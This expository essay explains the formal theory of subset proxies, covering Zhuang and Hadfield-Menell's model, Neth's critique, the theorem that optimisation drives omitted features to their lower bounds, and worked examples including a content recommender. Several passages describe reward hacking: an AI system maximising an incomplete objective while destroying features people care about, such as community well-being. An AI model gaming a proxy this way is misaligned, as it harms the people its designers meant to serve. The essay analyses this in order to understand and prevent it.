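# Subset proxies: judging when it is harmful to optimise a measure that leaves out features that matter

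## What a subset proxy is and why people use one

A subset proxy is a measure of success that depends on only some of the things that make an outcome good. Someone who tries to get healthier by raising their daily step count is using one. Walking affects health, but so do sleep, diet and friendships, which a step count doesn't measure. The philosopher Sven Neth named this kind of measure in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). His other everyday examples are test scores for education, gross domestic product for welfare and citation counts for good research.

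Problems arise when someone tries to raise the number for its own sake. A walker who gives up two hours of sleep a night to fit in more steps will raise the count but may well become less healthy. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a simplified objective by behaving in ways nobody wanted. Neth uses the term proxy failure for the general pattern in which true value eventually falls as someone maximises the proxy.

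People can still have good reason to use proxies. Every simplified measure distorts what it stands in for, more or less by definition, but one that people can read off lets them make decisions they otherwise couldn't. Whether a given subset proxy does harm depends on conditions that take a little technical setup to state.

### Features, true utility and the proxy

We can describe the state of the world as a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each number is the value of one feature, a real-valued aspect of the world that affects how good the world is. Some papers call features "attributes". One feature might be Ann's well-being and another Ben's, or a feature might describe the world as a whole, such as how much beauty it contains. A feature need not be valuable in itself. For example, the number of steps someone walks can be a feature because walking affects health.

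True utility, written u, is a function that takes all n numbers and returns a single number measuring how good the state is. "Good" can mean morally good, beautiful, or good for one particular person, and the mathematics stays the same. Somebody who cares about fairness can build it into u. Nobody needs to be able to write u down, which would be impossible for anything as complex as health or education. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, so doubling every value or adding ten to each changes nothing that matters.

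But u must settle every trade-off, such as how much extra well-being for Ann would make up for a given loss to Ben. This assumes that a notoriously hard problem has been solved. Neth sets the problem aside, arguing that leaving features out causes trouble even if there is a correct way to trade them off. This seems fair, since knowing exactly how to trade sleep against exercise doesn't help someone who considers only exercise.

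The proxy, written û, is the function that someone maximises in place of u. A subset proxy takes only k of the n numbers as input, with k smaller than n:

u : Rⁿ → R  and  û : Rᵏ → R, where k < n.

The remaining n − k features are the omitted features ("unmentioned" in the papers). If only an omitted feature changes, true utility changes but the proxy does not.

### Why people leave features out

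People usually use a subset proxy because it is easier to measure than everything that matters. A phone counts steps for free, while a decent assessment of someone's overall health takes blood tests, interviews and judgement, and still misses things.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives an example from the design of AI systems. A company runs a service that recommends content to users, and its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity are harder and cost money to track, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the objective and leave out the other two. They care about community well-being but leave it out because they have no number for it that an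 optimisation algorithm could use.

Besides the difficulty of measurement, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that people care about so many features that listing them all for a machine is intractable. They compare the problem to incomplete contracts in economics. A contract between two firms never covers every eventuality, because the people drafting it make mistakes, courts can't enforce some terms, and thinking of everything takes a lot of time and effort. Designers of AI systems leave gaps for similar reasons. The model represents all these reasons as a limit on how many features the proxy may include.

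The cap hides a practical difference. A designer can later add a feature they forgot, but not one for which no instrument exists. The lack of an instrument also rules out any remedy that involves measuring the feature. Neth emphasises features that are difficult or impossible to measure, which makes his version of the problem harder to fix.

### Two other kinds of proxy

A proxy that uses every feature can still go wrong, and can even do worse than one that leaves a feature out. Suppose true utility is αx + βy, where the weights α and β measure how much x and y matter, and nobody knows the weights. A natural fallback is x + y, which includes both features but is too simple because it weights them equally. If α = 3 and β = 1, true utility is 7 at x = 1, y = 4 and 8 at x = 2, y = 2. But x + y is 5 in the first state and 4 in the second, so it ranks them the wrong way round. The subset proxy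 x happens to rank them correctly (own figures).

A proxy can also depend on something other than what matters. Someone who cares only about x might optimise y, believing that y tends to be high where x is high. Neth calls this a correlated proxy. Raising a feature measured by a subset proxy makes the world at least somewhat better, other things equal, whereas raising y alone does nothing for x. Neth points out that the basic theorem about omitted features also applies to correlated proxies, because it requires only the proxy, not true utility, to rise with the features the proxy depends on. Representing the belief in the correlation would require probabilities, which the basic model lacks.

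Real measures don't always fit neatly into the categories of subset proxy and correlated proxy. Test scores look like a subset proxy if education is a bundle that includes the skills on the test as well as things like curiosity and judgement. They look more like a correlated proxy if a score is only evidence of learning, since a pupil with a leaked answer sheet gets a higher score and no more education. Citation counts seem closer to a correlated proxy for the same reason. Gross domestic product fits the subset description better, because people do want many of the goods and services that go into it. Anyone applying the results about subset proxies to a real measure has to decide first what the features are, which is partly a matter of choice.

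### The parts of the model

To work out what happens when someone maximises a subset proxy, we have to specify what limits them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model for this, which Neth uses with small changes.

Resources are finite, and a cost function c says which combinations of features they allow. A state s is affordable if c(s) ≤ 0, so a cost of exactly zero means that the budget is used up. Each feature i also has a lower bound bᵢ, the lowest value it can take (nobody sleeps fewer than zero hours). A feasible state is one that is affordable and respects every lower bound:

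S = {s : c(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i}.

The world begins in a feasible state, called the starting state. An optimiser then moves the world, through feasible states only, towards one where the proxy is as high as possible. The optimiser could be an AI system, a government department or a person with a pedometer. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it is a robot, and the human who wants the world improved can act only by choosing the robot's proxy.

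Neither paper specifies the route the optimiser takes to raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, so the human knows that the proxy will go up but not how. This makes the results general, since anything proved has to hold for every route the optimiser might take. But true utility may climb for a long time before it falls on one route and drop straight away on another, and the bare model can't be used to distinguish the two.

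True utility, the proxy and the cost function are all assumed to be continuous and strictly increasing in each feature they depend on. Continuity means that a tiny change in the features never makes a function's value jump.

For true utility, strict increase means that more of any feature is always better if the rest stay the same. Something bad, like pollution, therefore has to be recoded as something good, like clean air. Something that is good only up to a point, like hours of sleep, needs similar recoding, perhaps as closeness to the ideal amount. For the cost function, strict increase means that more of any feature always uses up more resources. This assumption matters much more, because it implies that once the budget is exhausted, nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. It therefore builds in a trade-off between measured and omitted features, and whether that trade-off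 exists in a real case needs to be checked.

Rising costs alone don't guarantee that the proxy has a highest value. Neth guarantees one by assuming that the set of feasible states is closed and bounded. Without that assumption, a cost function can keep rising but level off before it reaches zero, the limit for feasible states. Every state would then be feasible, and the proxy could grow forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's definitions allow for a proxy that grows without limit. For most practical purposes, it is enough to add the assumption that sufficiently large amounts of any feature push the cost above zero.

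### What the model leaves out

The basic model contains no uncertainty. It also has no other agents, so nobody games the measure, competes with the optimiser or resists it, and every change in the world comes from the optimiser. The model doesn't specify the route that optimisation takes, so the results concern where it ends up in the long run. Neth concedes that they imply nothing about how soon optimisation gets there without further assumptions about the route. A school that will abandon its test-score target in two years may never get near the state that the theorems describe.

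Uncertainty is the easiest of these to add back, at least in part. In an appendix, Neth suggests reading each number sᵢ as the expected value of feature i, which is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. Each state is then a gamble, the optimiser chooses among gambles, and all the results still hold.

The drawback is that true utility can now respond only to the averages, and not to how features vary together. Suppose one gamble gives either Ann or Ben 10 units of well-being and the other person none, depending on a coin toss. A second gamble gives both of them 10 units or both of them none. Each person's expected well-being is 5 units in either gamble, so the gambles are equally good under this reading of the model (own example). Someone who minds inequality would prefer the second gamble, because the first always leaves Ann and Ben unequal and the second never does.

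### A two-feature example

Neth's simplest example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is their sum, u = x + y. Beauty may be hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The feasible states are those with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,  x ≥ 0  and  y ≥ 0.

In the notation above, the cost function is c = 2ˣ + 2ʸ − 20 and both lower bounds are zero. We can treat 20 as a budget, with 2ˣ going to happiness and 2ʸ to beauty. Each extra unit of a feature then uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before it. For example, raising x from 1 to 2 uses 2, and raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8.

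The state (3, 3) uses 16 of the 20, so x can still rise a little without lowering y. The state (4, 2) uses all 20, so raising x further means lowering y. The state (4, 4) would need 32, so it is out of reach. True utility is 6 at both (3, 3) and (4, 2), while the proxy is 3 at (3, 3) and 4 at (4, 2). Moving from (3, 3) to (4, 2) therefore raises the proxy by a third but leaves true utility unchanged (own arithmetic). An optimiser would continue past (4, 2), because x can go higher still.

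The set-up doesn't fix a starting state. Neth tries both (3, 3) and (2, 2), and the choice turns out to matter.

### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, raised this worry in 2009, before the model was published. He argued in *Value is Fragile* that a mind could have almost all human values, lack one, and still produce a worthless future. In his best-known example, a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He claimed that more than one such omission would make the future worthless, but not that every omission would. He offered thought experiments rather than a proof, and said the case rested on many of his earlier posts.

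His claim is also stronger than the two-feature example can express. When true utility is x + y, x contributes the same amount whatever the value of y. A product such as x · y, which is zero whenever y is zero, comes closer to what he had in mind, although it breaks the assumption of strict increase because raising x adds nothing when y = 0.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the point in mathematical terms five years later, in a comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth of AI*. If a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He likened this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The later definition of a subset proxy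 uses the same n and k, but Russell didn't specify in his comment when variables would be pushed to extremes or how bad the result would be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to answer that by adding the cost function, the lower bounds and the optimiser, and looking for the exact conditions under which maximising any incomplete proxy must cause harm. They were writing about AI systems that pursue a designer's partial instructions. Neth noticed that the mathematics isn't specific to machines and applied it to public policy and to decision theory in general. He also thinks their condition for harm is too weak in one respect and too strong in another, and he proposes two replacements.

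### Harmful compared with what?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "harmful", which can refer to two different comparisons. Neth gives each a measure. Write s* for the feasible state that maximises the proxy, and suppose for simplicity that there is only one. Then

ideal proxy loss = (highest u among feasible states) − u(s*)

actual proxy loss = u(starting state) − u(s*).

Ideal proxy loss is how far the result falls short of the best achievable with the same resources. Actual proxy loss is how far it falls below the state before optimisation began. That starting state was also achievable, so it can't be better than the best achievable state, and the ideal loss is always at least as large as the actual loss. The actual loss is negative if the result is better than the starting state. For example, a department that chases publication counts may do better research than it did last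 year, but worse research than it could have done with the same hours.

Which comparison matters depends on the alternative. If someone could find out what true utility is and maximise that instead, doing so is worthwhile as long as the utility given up in the process doesn't exceed the ideal loss. If the only other option is to leave things alone, the actual loss is what matters. One of Neth's two replacement conditions guarantees that the ideal loss is positive, and the other guarantees that the actual loss is positive.

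## Working out what optimisation does to the omitted features

Both kinds of loss depend on the state where the optimiser ends up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem pins down part of that state without any information about true utility. Suppose the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each measured feature, and the optimiser moves through feasible states so that the proxy approaches the highest value any of them allows. If the path converges, meaning that it closes in on one particular state s*, then every omitted feature is at its lower bound there:

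s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted feature k.

Neth gives the example of a department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. The count doesn't measure how original or significant the papers are, and staff have limited hours. As long as they spend some of those hours on better ideas, the department can raise its count by moving that time to writing more papers. It ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

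### The proof

Suppose the theorem is false, and some omitted feature k is above its lower bound in s*. We can lower that feature by a small amount ε without passing the bound. The cost function strictly increases in every feature, so the cost is now below c(s*). Since c(s*) was at most zero, there is some budget to spare.

We can spend it on a measured feature j. The cost function is continuous, so a small enough increase δ > 0 in feature j won't push the cost above zero. Call the new state s′. It differs from s* in two places:

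s′ₖ = s*ₖ − ε  and  s′ⱼ = s*ⱼ + δ.

This state is feasible, because its cost is at most zero and every feature is at or above its lower bound. The proxy ignores feature k and strictly increases in feature j, so û(s′) > û(s*). But the proxy is continuous, and its values along the path approach the highest feasible value, so û(s*) must equal that value and no feasible state can exceed it. This contradiction shows that feature k is at its lower bound at s*. The same argument works for every other omitted feature.

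The sizes of ε and δ can be very different. A department that gives up a project's worth of originality for a hundredth of an extra paper has still raised its count. Someone who cared about originality would refuse that exchange, but optimising only the count gives no reason to refuse it.

The argument doesn't use the true utility u, so the omitted features would end at their lower bounds even if they were worthless, or if less of them were better. We can therefore apply the theorem without writing down u, but we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the optimisation was harmful.

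Convergence is a substantive condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, where the proxy may grow forever and the path may never settle. A path can also fail to converge because several states tie for the highest proxy value and the optimiser drifts among them. In this second case, the result still holds under Neth's assumption that the feasible states form a closed and bounded set. Any state that the path repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to must maximise the proxy, and the proof applies to each such state. The omitted features therefore still approach their lower bounds, even if the measured ones never stop moving (own derivation).

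### Solving the two-feature example

In the example with happiness x and beauty y, true utility is u = x + y and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Since 2ˣ × 2ʸ = 2ˣ⁺ʸ, true utility is highest when the product of 2ˣ and 2ʸ is highest. Two numbers that add up to 20 have the largest product when they are equal, so the best state has 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and u ≈ 6.64.

By the theorem, an optimiser that maximises happiness, x, pushes beauty to its lower bound of zero. Zero beauty still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the budget, so the remaining 19 goes to happiness, giving x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25. True utility at the end state, (4.25, 0), is 4.25.

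Suppose the world starts at (2, 2), where u = 4 and 8 of the budget of 20 is in use. One possible path first raises happiness and leaves beauty alone until the budget runs out at (4, 2), where true utility is 6. From there, happiness can rise only if beauty falls. At (4, 2), a small reduction in beauty allows a gain in happiness only a quarter as large, because 2ʸ is 4 and 2ˣ is 16. By the end of the path, the gain is only a nineteenth as large as the reduction. Over this second stretch, beauty falls by 2 units, happiness rises by about 0.25 units, and true utility drops from 6 to 4.25 (own calculation).

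Most of the loss comes when the proxy is already near its maximum. When x reaches 4.1 on this path, the proxy is within 4 per cent of its maximum, but y is still about 1.5, three quarters of the original beauty, and true utility is about 5.6. Gaining the last few per cent of the proxy removes the rest of the beauty (own arithmetic).

Other paths from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0) produce different histories. Happiness rises throughout each path in this table, so they all count as successful optimisation of the proxy (own calculations).

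| Path from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0) | True utility on the way |
|---|---|
| Raise x to 4 first, then trade y for more x | Rises from 4 to 6, then falls to 4.25 |
| Go in a straight line | Rises slowly from 4 to 4.25 and never falls |
| Go straight to (2.1, 0), then raise x | Falls from 4 to 2.1, then rises to 4.25 |

The third path is wasteful because it gives up beauty long before the budget requires it, but the bare model doesn't rule it out. On the second path, an observer who tracked true utility would see steady improvement and no warning, although true utility could have reached 6.64 with the same resources.

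### Solving the recommendation example

The same method works with more features. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example, true utility is the plain sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four features may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen:

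u = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄  and  s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² ≤ 100.

The example sets no lower bounds. A square increases only for values of zero or more, so I'll give each feature a lower bound of zero to satisfy the theorem's assumption about costs. The end state would be the same without this bound. A diversity of −1 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 1, so the optimiser would gain nothing by going below zero.

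We can take the designers' proxy to be the sum of revenue and engagement quality. By the theorem, optimising it drives diversity and community well-being to zero, which leaves the whole 100 for the two measured features. An equal split gives the largest sum, so each ends at √50 ≈ 7.07. True utility at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) is 14.14. The best feasible state has all four features at 5 and a true utility of 20.

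Whether the service ends up worse depends on its starting state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that it first ranks content at random or in order of time, which leaves diversity and well-being high, but they give no numbers for this. Their supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), repeats the theorem and its proof but leaves out the example. The starting state used here, (2, 3, 5, 6), is therefore invented. The squares of its values add up to 74, which leaves 26 of the budget unused. Its true utility is 16, and maximising the proxy lowers that to 14.14 (own calculation).

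True utility may rise a long way before that. If the service first raises revenue and engagement quality and leaves diversity and well-being where they are, it can bring the first two to about 4.42 each before the budget runs out. True utility is then about 19.8, close to its maximum. If diversity and well-being then shrink in proportion to each other, and the freed budget goes equally to the two measured features, true utility doesn't fall below its starting value of 16 until the proxy reaches about 14.0, or 99 per cent of its maximum of 14.14 (own calculation).

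In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot of the example, true utility also rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. They tried every other pair of features as the proxy and found that true utility eventually dropped below its starting value each time. With the numbers used here, true utility ends at 14.14 for every pair, because all four features enter the sum and the budget in the same way. If community well-being replaced revenue in the proxy, revenue would collapse instead of well-being.

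The 99 per cent figure comes from one invented starting point and one simple path, so it can't be applied to real recommendation services. But the example does show that a theorem about the end of optimisation can be true of a system that does good for nearly all the time it runs. Stopping this service at 95 per cent of the highest possible proxy value would have given a good result.

### What the theorem leaves open

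An end state with a feature at its lower bound need not be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark of their own theorem that it is "not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". Suppose happiness mattered twenty times as much as beauty, so that true utility were 20x + y with the same budget. The best feasible state would then be (4.25, 0), which is also where an optimiser of x ends up. Giving up the last of the beauty adds only a little happiness, but enough to raise true utility (own example).

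The harm also depends on the height of the lower bound. If beauty couldn't fall below 3, maximising happiness would leave happiness at about 3.58 and beauty at 3. True utility would then be 6.58, and the best possible is 6.64 (own arithmetic). Few people would object to that loss, even though the omitted feature is again at its minimum. Very low bounds raise the possibility of unlimited harm, but establishing that takes a further theorem.

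The theorem also gives no timetable, because it assumes so little about the path optimisation takes. Neth quotes Keynes's line that in the long run we are all dead. One school might take a term to eliminate everything its test omits and another might take a century, and both would satisfy the theorem.

A more recent definition of optimisation has the same gap. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) mainly study proxies that leave no feature out, but their definition of an optimiser applies to any target. They describe an optimiser by a number for its power and a set of probabilities over states of the world. At zero power, the probabilities do not change. More power never lowers the expected value of the target, and as power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where the target is close to its highest value.

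Two of their examples meet this definition but behave very differently. A Boltzmann optimiser multiplies each state's initial probability by e raised to the product of the optimisation power and the target's value, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. As the power increases, it gradually shifts probability towards states with higher values. The other optimiser puts all the probability on a single best state as soon as its power is above zero.

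We can compare the two optimisers on three states from the two-feature example, (2, 2), (4, 2) and (4.25, 0), with x as the target and each state equally likely at first. Expected true utility begins at 4.75. Under the Boltzmann optimiser it is 4.96 at a power of 1 and 4.38 at a power of 10, and it approaches 4.25 as power grows. Under the other optimiser it is 4.25 at any power above zero (own calculation). The definition allows both a slow decline and an immediate one, so working out how long a proxy stays safe requires studying the particular optimiser. The definition also doesn't tie power to time, money or computing resources.

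### How much work the assumptions do

The proof is short, and some of its first reviewers wondered how much it established. One anonymous reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, wrote that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and worried that a hasty reader would think more was happening than really was. In the reviewer's paraphrase of the theorem, if moving in one direction always makes more utility available from moving in others, an optimal agent will move as far as possible in that direction. The reviewer suggested simpler functions and more pictures, and raised the paper's score after the authors agreed to simplify.

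I think the reviewer is right about the theorem. The first step of its proof assumes that cutting an omitted feature frees some of the budget. If volunteers look after a school's garden at no cost to the school, closing it would free no money or teaching time, so a head teacher who cares only about test scores would gain nothing by closing it. The cost function is flat in that feature, and the theorem no longer implies that the school will close the garden. The case for closing it is weaker still if pupils who use the garden also do better in tests, since the measured and omitted features then rise together.

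The last step assumes that the proxy keeps rising. Suppose that happiness in the two-feature example counts only up to a value of 4. Then (4, 2) achieves the highest possible proxy value and has a true utility of 6. The optimiser could stop there or at (4, 0), which has the same proxy value but a true utility of only 4. The cap therefore removes the pressure to reduce beauty but doesn't protect it (own example).

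A second reviewer objected that the paper hadn't justified its assumption that true utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each feature. That may matter for the paper's other results, but it doesn't affect this one, because the proof doesn't use true utility. The same reviewer thought it obvious that a user could lose a lot when the objective covers only some features. Examples of this are easy to invent, but they can't establish a result as general as the theorem, which covers every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one feature and every path that converges.

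The theorem also sharpens Russell's remark that optimisers "often" push omitted variables to extremes. Under its conditions this always happens, and the extreme is always the low one, because high values of an omitted feature use up budget that could raise the proxy. The NeurIPS area chair for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper listed hard-to-follow conditions among the concerns raised, but thought the authors' plan for dealing with this was reasonable and wanted more theory papers that formalise "accepted lore". Writing the lore out as assumptions lets people debate them one at a time. The head teacher's critics, for instance, can begin by finding out whether closing the garden would free any resources.

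## Testing whether the harm can grow without limit

If cutting an omitted feature does free resources, the next step is to find out how bad the result can get. If beauty can't fall below zero, cutting it can do only limited damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which the damage has no limit, whichever features the proxy omits. Neth calls their condition Compactness.

### What Compactness means

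Pick any level of true utility and call it ℓ. Then collect all the affordable states that are at least that good:

A(ℓ) = {s : c(s) ≤ 0 and u(s) ≥ ℓ}.

Compactness holds if this set is closed and bounded for every ℓ. The set is always closed when u and c are continuous, so we only need to check that it is bounded, meaning that every feature stays between two finite limits. Roughly, someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or drop below ℓ.

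The definition ignores lower bounds, so it allows a state with a beauty of −1,000 even if beauty can't go below zero. The theorem is about what happens as the lower bounds get lower, so it needs a condition that doesn't depend on their values.

The two-feature example satisfies Compactness. Since 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, neither happiness nor beauty can exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32. If their sum must be at least 4, neither can fall below about −0.26 (own calculation). The same reasoning gives upper and lower bounds on both features for any other minimum sum.

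### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is that Compactness is equivalent to the following condition: for every level ℓ, every continuous and strictly increasing subset proxy, and every omitted feature k, there is a threshold B such that, if the lower bound of feature k is below B, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility to ℓ or lower.

We have to choose the disaster first, as severe as we like, then a proxy and one of its omitted features, before asking how far that feature must be able to fall. Neth's restatement has "some" omitted feature where the original has "every". The original is more useful for judging a proxy, because it makes a low enough bound on any one omitted feature sufficient for the disaster.

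The theorem compares many possible worlds with different lower bounds. In a single world where every feature has a finite bound and the feasible states form a closed and bounded set, true utility can't fall below some minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell sometimes state the result more strongly, writing that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". This stronger claim requires an omitted feature with no lower bound.

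### Why it holds

Suppose first that Compactness holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fix the bounds on all features except k and look at the states in A(ℓ) that respect those bounds. A continuous function has a maximum on a closed and bounded set, so one of these states has the highest proxy value. Starting from that state, we can lower feature k a little and use the freed resources to raise a measured feature. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in A(ℓ), and it is feasible if feature k's bound is low enough. An optimiser that gets close enough to the highest feasible proxy value must therefore leave A(ℓ), so true utility drops below ℓ.

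A shorter argument works when the optimiser's path converges (own derivation). By the first theorem, feature k ends at its lower bound. Compactness implies that feature k has a lowest value within A(ℓ). If its bound is below that value, the end state can't belong to A(ℓ). Since the end state is affordable, its true utility must then be below ℓ. The threshold B can therefore be the lowest value of feature k within A(ℓ), whatever the proxy and the other bounds are.

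If Compactness fails, then for some level of true utility ℓ, some feature grows or falls without limit across the feasible states at least that good. If the feature grows, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it as the entire proxy and send the optimiser through those states in turn. Between each pair, it passes through a state that has the smaller of the two values for every feature, which is therefore also feasible. The proxy grows without limit, while true utility keeps returning to ℓ or higher. If the feature falls, they omit it and build a proxy from the others that rises along a similar path.

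This half of the proof is less tidy. The paths don't account for lower bounds, although the theorem is about them. In the falling-feature case, the method used to extend the proxy to all states guarantees that the proxy is continuous but not that it is strictly increasing.

A simpler construction avoids both problems if we keep the assumption that enough of any feature exceeds the budget (own derivation). Some feature k must then fall without limit among the states in A(ℓ). We can choose a state in A(ℓ) where k is as low as we like, and set every feature's lower bound to its value in that state. Every feasible state then has at least as much of every feature as the chosen state, so true utility can't go below ℓ. Therefore no threshold on feature k can guarantee true utility below ℓ for all choices of the other bounds.

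### Lowering the bound on beauty

We can illustrate the theorem by letting beauty go below zero in the two-feature example. Negative beauty can represent ugliness, since the zero point is only a convention. The proxy is still happiness, x, and the budget 20 (own calculations).

| Lower bound on beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
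| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the bound from 0 to −100 raises happiness by only about 0.07, but the optimiser still makes the exchange. If the world starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, optimisation leaves it slightly better off with a bound of 0 and worse off with a bound of −1. The gain becomes a loss at a bound of about −0.26, the threshold found above for a level of 4.

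In a real case, this test means asking how much harm can result if the omitted feature falls to its minimum. A paper without an original idea may be worthless, but it probably can't be much worse than that. Community well-being can fall much further, to the point where people are afraid of their neighbours. A department that ignores originality and a recommendation service that ignores well-being both use subset proxies, but the service can do much more harm.

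### When Compactness fails

Neth gives an example in which the feasible states are those with x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Repeating this exchange raises true utility without limit, so the set of good feasible states is unbounded and Compactness fails.

Suppose the proxy is y and the lower bound on x is b. The optimiser ends at x = b and y = 5 − b, where true utility is

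b + 2(5 − b) = 10 − b.

This is also the best feasible state. Lowering the bound raises true utility, from 10 when b is 0 to 20 when b is −10.

If the proxy is x instead, and y has lower bound b, the optimiser ends at x = 5 − b and y = b. True utility there is 5 + b, which falls without limit as b decreases. For example, it is 5 when b is 0 and −5 when b is −10 (own calculation).

When Compactness fails, unlimited harm isn't guaranteed for every subset proxy, but a particular proxy may still be unsafe. A narrower test for a single proxy is to work out the end state for lower and lower bounds on an omitted feature and see whether true utility keeps falling.

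### A shortcut using sensitivity

Checking Compactness directly means examining a separate set for every level of true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a sufficient condition that is easier to check. It uses the sensitivity of a feature, which is the gain in true utility from a small increase in the feature, divided by what that increase costs:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂u/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ).

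Compactness is guaranteed if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each feature never rises as there is more of that feature, and it tends to zero.
- True utility and the cost function are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature.
- The cost of a small increase in any feature, per unit, always stays above some fixed positive number.

This works because the budget is limited, so making one feature enormous takes resources from the others. True utility doesn't become less sensitive to those other features as they shrink, so each unit of budget taken from them reduces it by at least a certain amount. Each unit moved to the enormous feature adds almost nothing, so the losses eventually outweigh the gains. The requirement on costs prevents a feature from falling forever while freeing so little budget that true utility hardly changes.

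Diminishing returns of this kind are common. An extra thousand steps a day probably does much less for someone who already walks twenty thousand than for someone who walks two thousand. In the example with x + y ≤ 5, by contrast, the sensitivities of x and y stay at 1 and 2 however large the features become, so the condition isn't met.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-feature example shows. True utility and cost in the example are both sums of separate terms, and the sensitivity of beauty, 1/(2ʸ ln 2), tends to zero as y grows. But the marginal cost of beauty, 2ʸ ln 2, tends to zero as y falls, so it has no positive lower bound. Compactness still holds, because each unit of beauty lost lowers true utility by exactly 1, no matter how little budget that frees (own derivation).

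### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example doesn't meet all the conditions of their second theorem, although they claim it does and use this to explain why true utility eventually drops for every pair of measured features. The theorem assumes that cost strictly increases in every feature, but the example's cost is a sum of squares, which decreases as a negative feature rises towards zero. The sets in the definition of Compactness are bounded, as required, because the budget keeps every affordable state within a distance of 10 from the origin.

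Going below zero frees no budget, so true utility still ends at 14.14 however low the bounds on diversity and well-being are. The highest possible true utility is 20, so the service can lose at most 5.86. A service that started at (2, 2, 4, 4), with a true utility of 12, would end up better off (own calculation). Whether true utility ends below its starting value therefore depends on the starting state, which the second theorem doesn't involve.

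A different cost function would let the harm grow without limit. Suppose we replace each square with 2 raised to the power of the feature and keep the total limit of 100. With lower bounds of zero on diversity and well-being, maximising revenue plus engagement quality gives a true utility of about 11.2. That falls to about 1.3 if diversity can drop to −10, and to about −8.7 if it can drop to −20 (own calculations). Both cost functions are plausible ways to represent limited attention when the features are positive. They differ on whether making a bad feed even less diverse would keep freeing attention for something else, which can only be settled by studying the service.

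### Neth's objections

One of Neth's two objections to using Compactness as a general account of proxy failure is that it is too weak. It can hold even when optimisation does no harm, because the bounds that exist may not be low enough. This happens in the two-feature example when it starts at (2, 2) with a lower bound of zero on beauty. To show that harm occurs in a particular case, we need to know something about the actual bounds or the starting state. Neth's own conditions, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance, use such information.

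His other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out every utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true utility can never be less than zero, and choose zero as the level ℓ. Every state within the budget then meets that level. But features can be lowered indefinitely without exceeding the budget, so the set of these states is unbounded and Compactness fails.

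Proxy optimisation can go wrong in much the same way when utility is bounded. Neth keeps the two-feature example but replaces x + y with the sigmoid function of x + y, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)).

The new function ranks all states in the same order as before. The best feasible state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and the optimiser still goes to (4.25, 0). True utility is about 0.999 at the best state and 0.986 at the end state. With a lower bound of −5 on beauty, true utility would end at about 0.34 (own calculations).

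Neth proves that adding a constant to true utility or multiplying it by a positive number never affects whether Compactness holds. The sigmoid keeps states in the same order, but it turns an example that satisfies Compactness into one that doesn't. So the condition depends on how much better some states are than others, and a ranking from worst to best isn't enough to apply it.

Neth adds that there is independent reason to doubt unbounded utility, because it causes problems in decisions under uncertainty. For example, a gamble could carry a one-in-two chance of losing 2 units of utility, a one-in-four chance of losing 4, a one-in-eight chance of losing 8, and so on (own example). Each possibility contributes −1 to the expected value, so the total is minus infinity. Even a tiny chance of facing this gamble would then outweigh any finite benefit.

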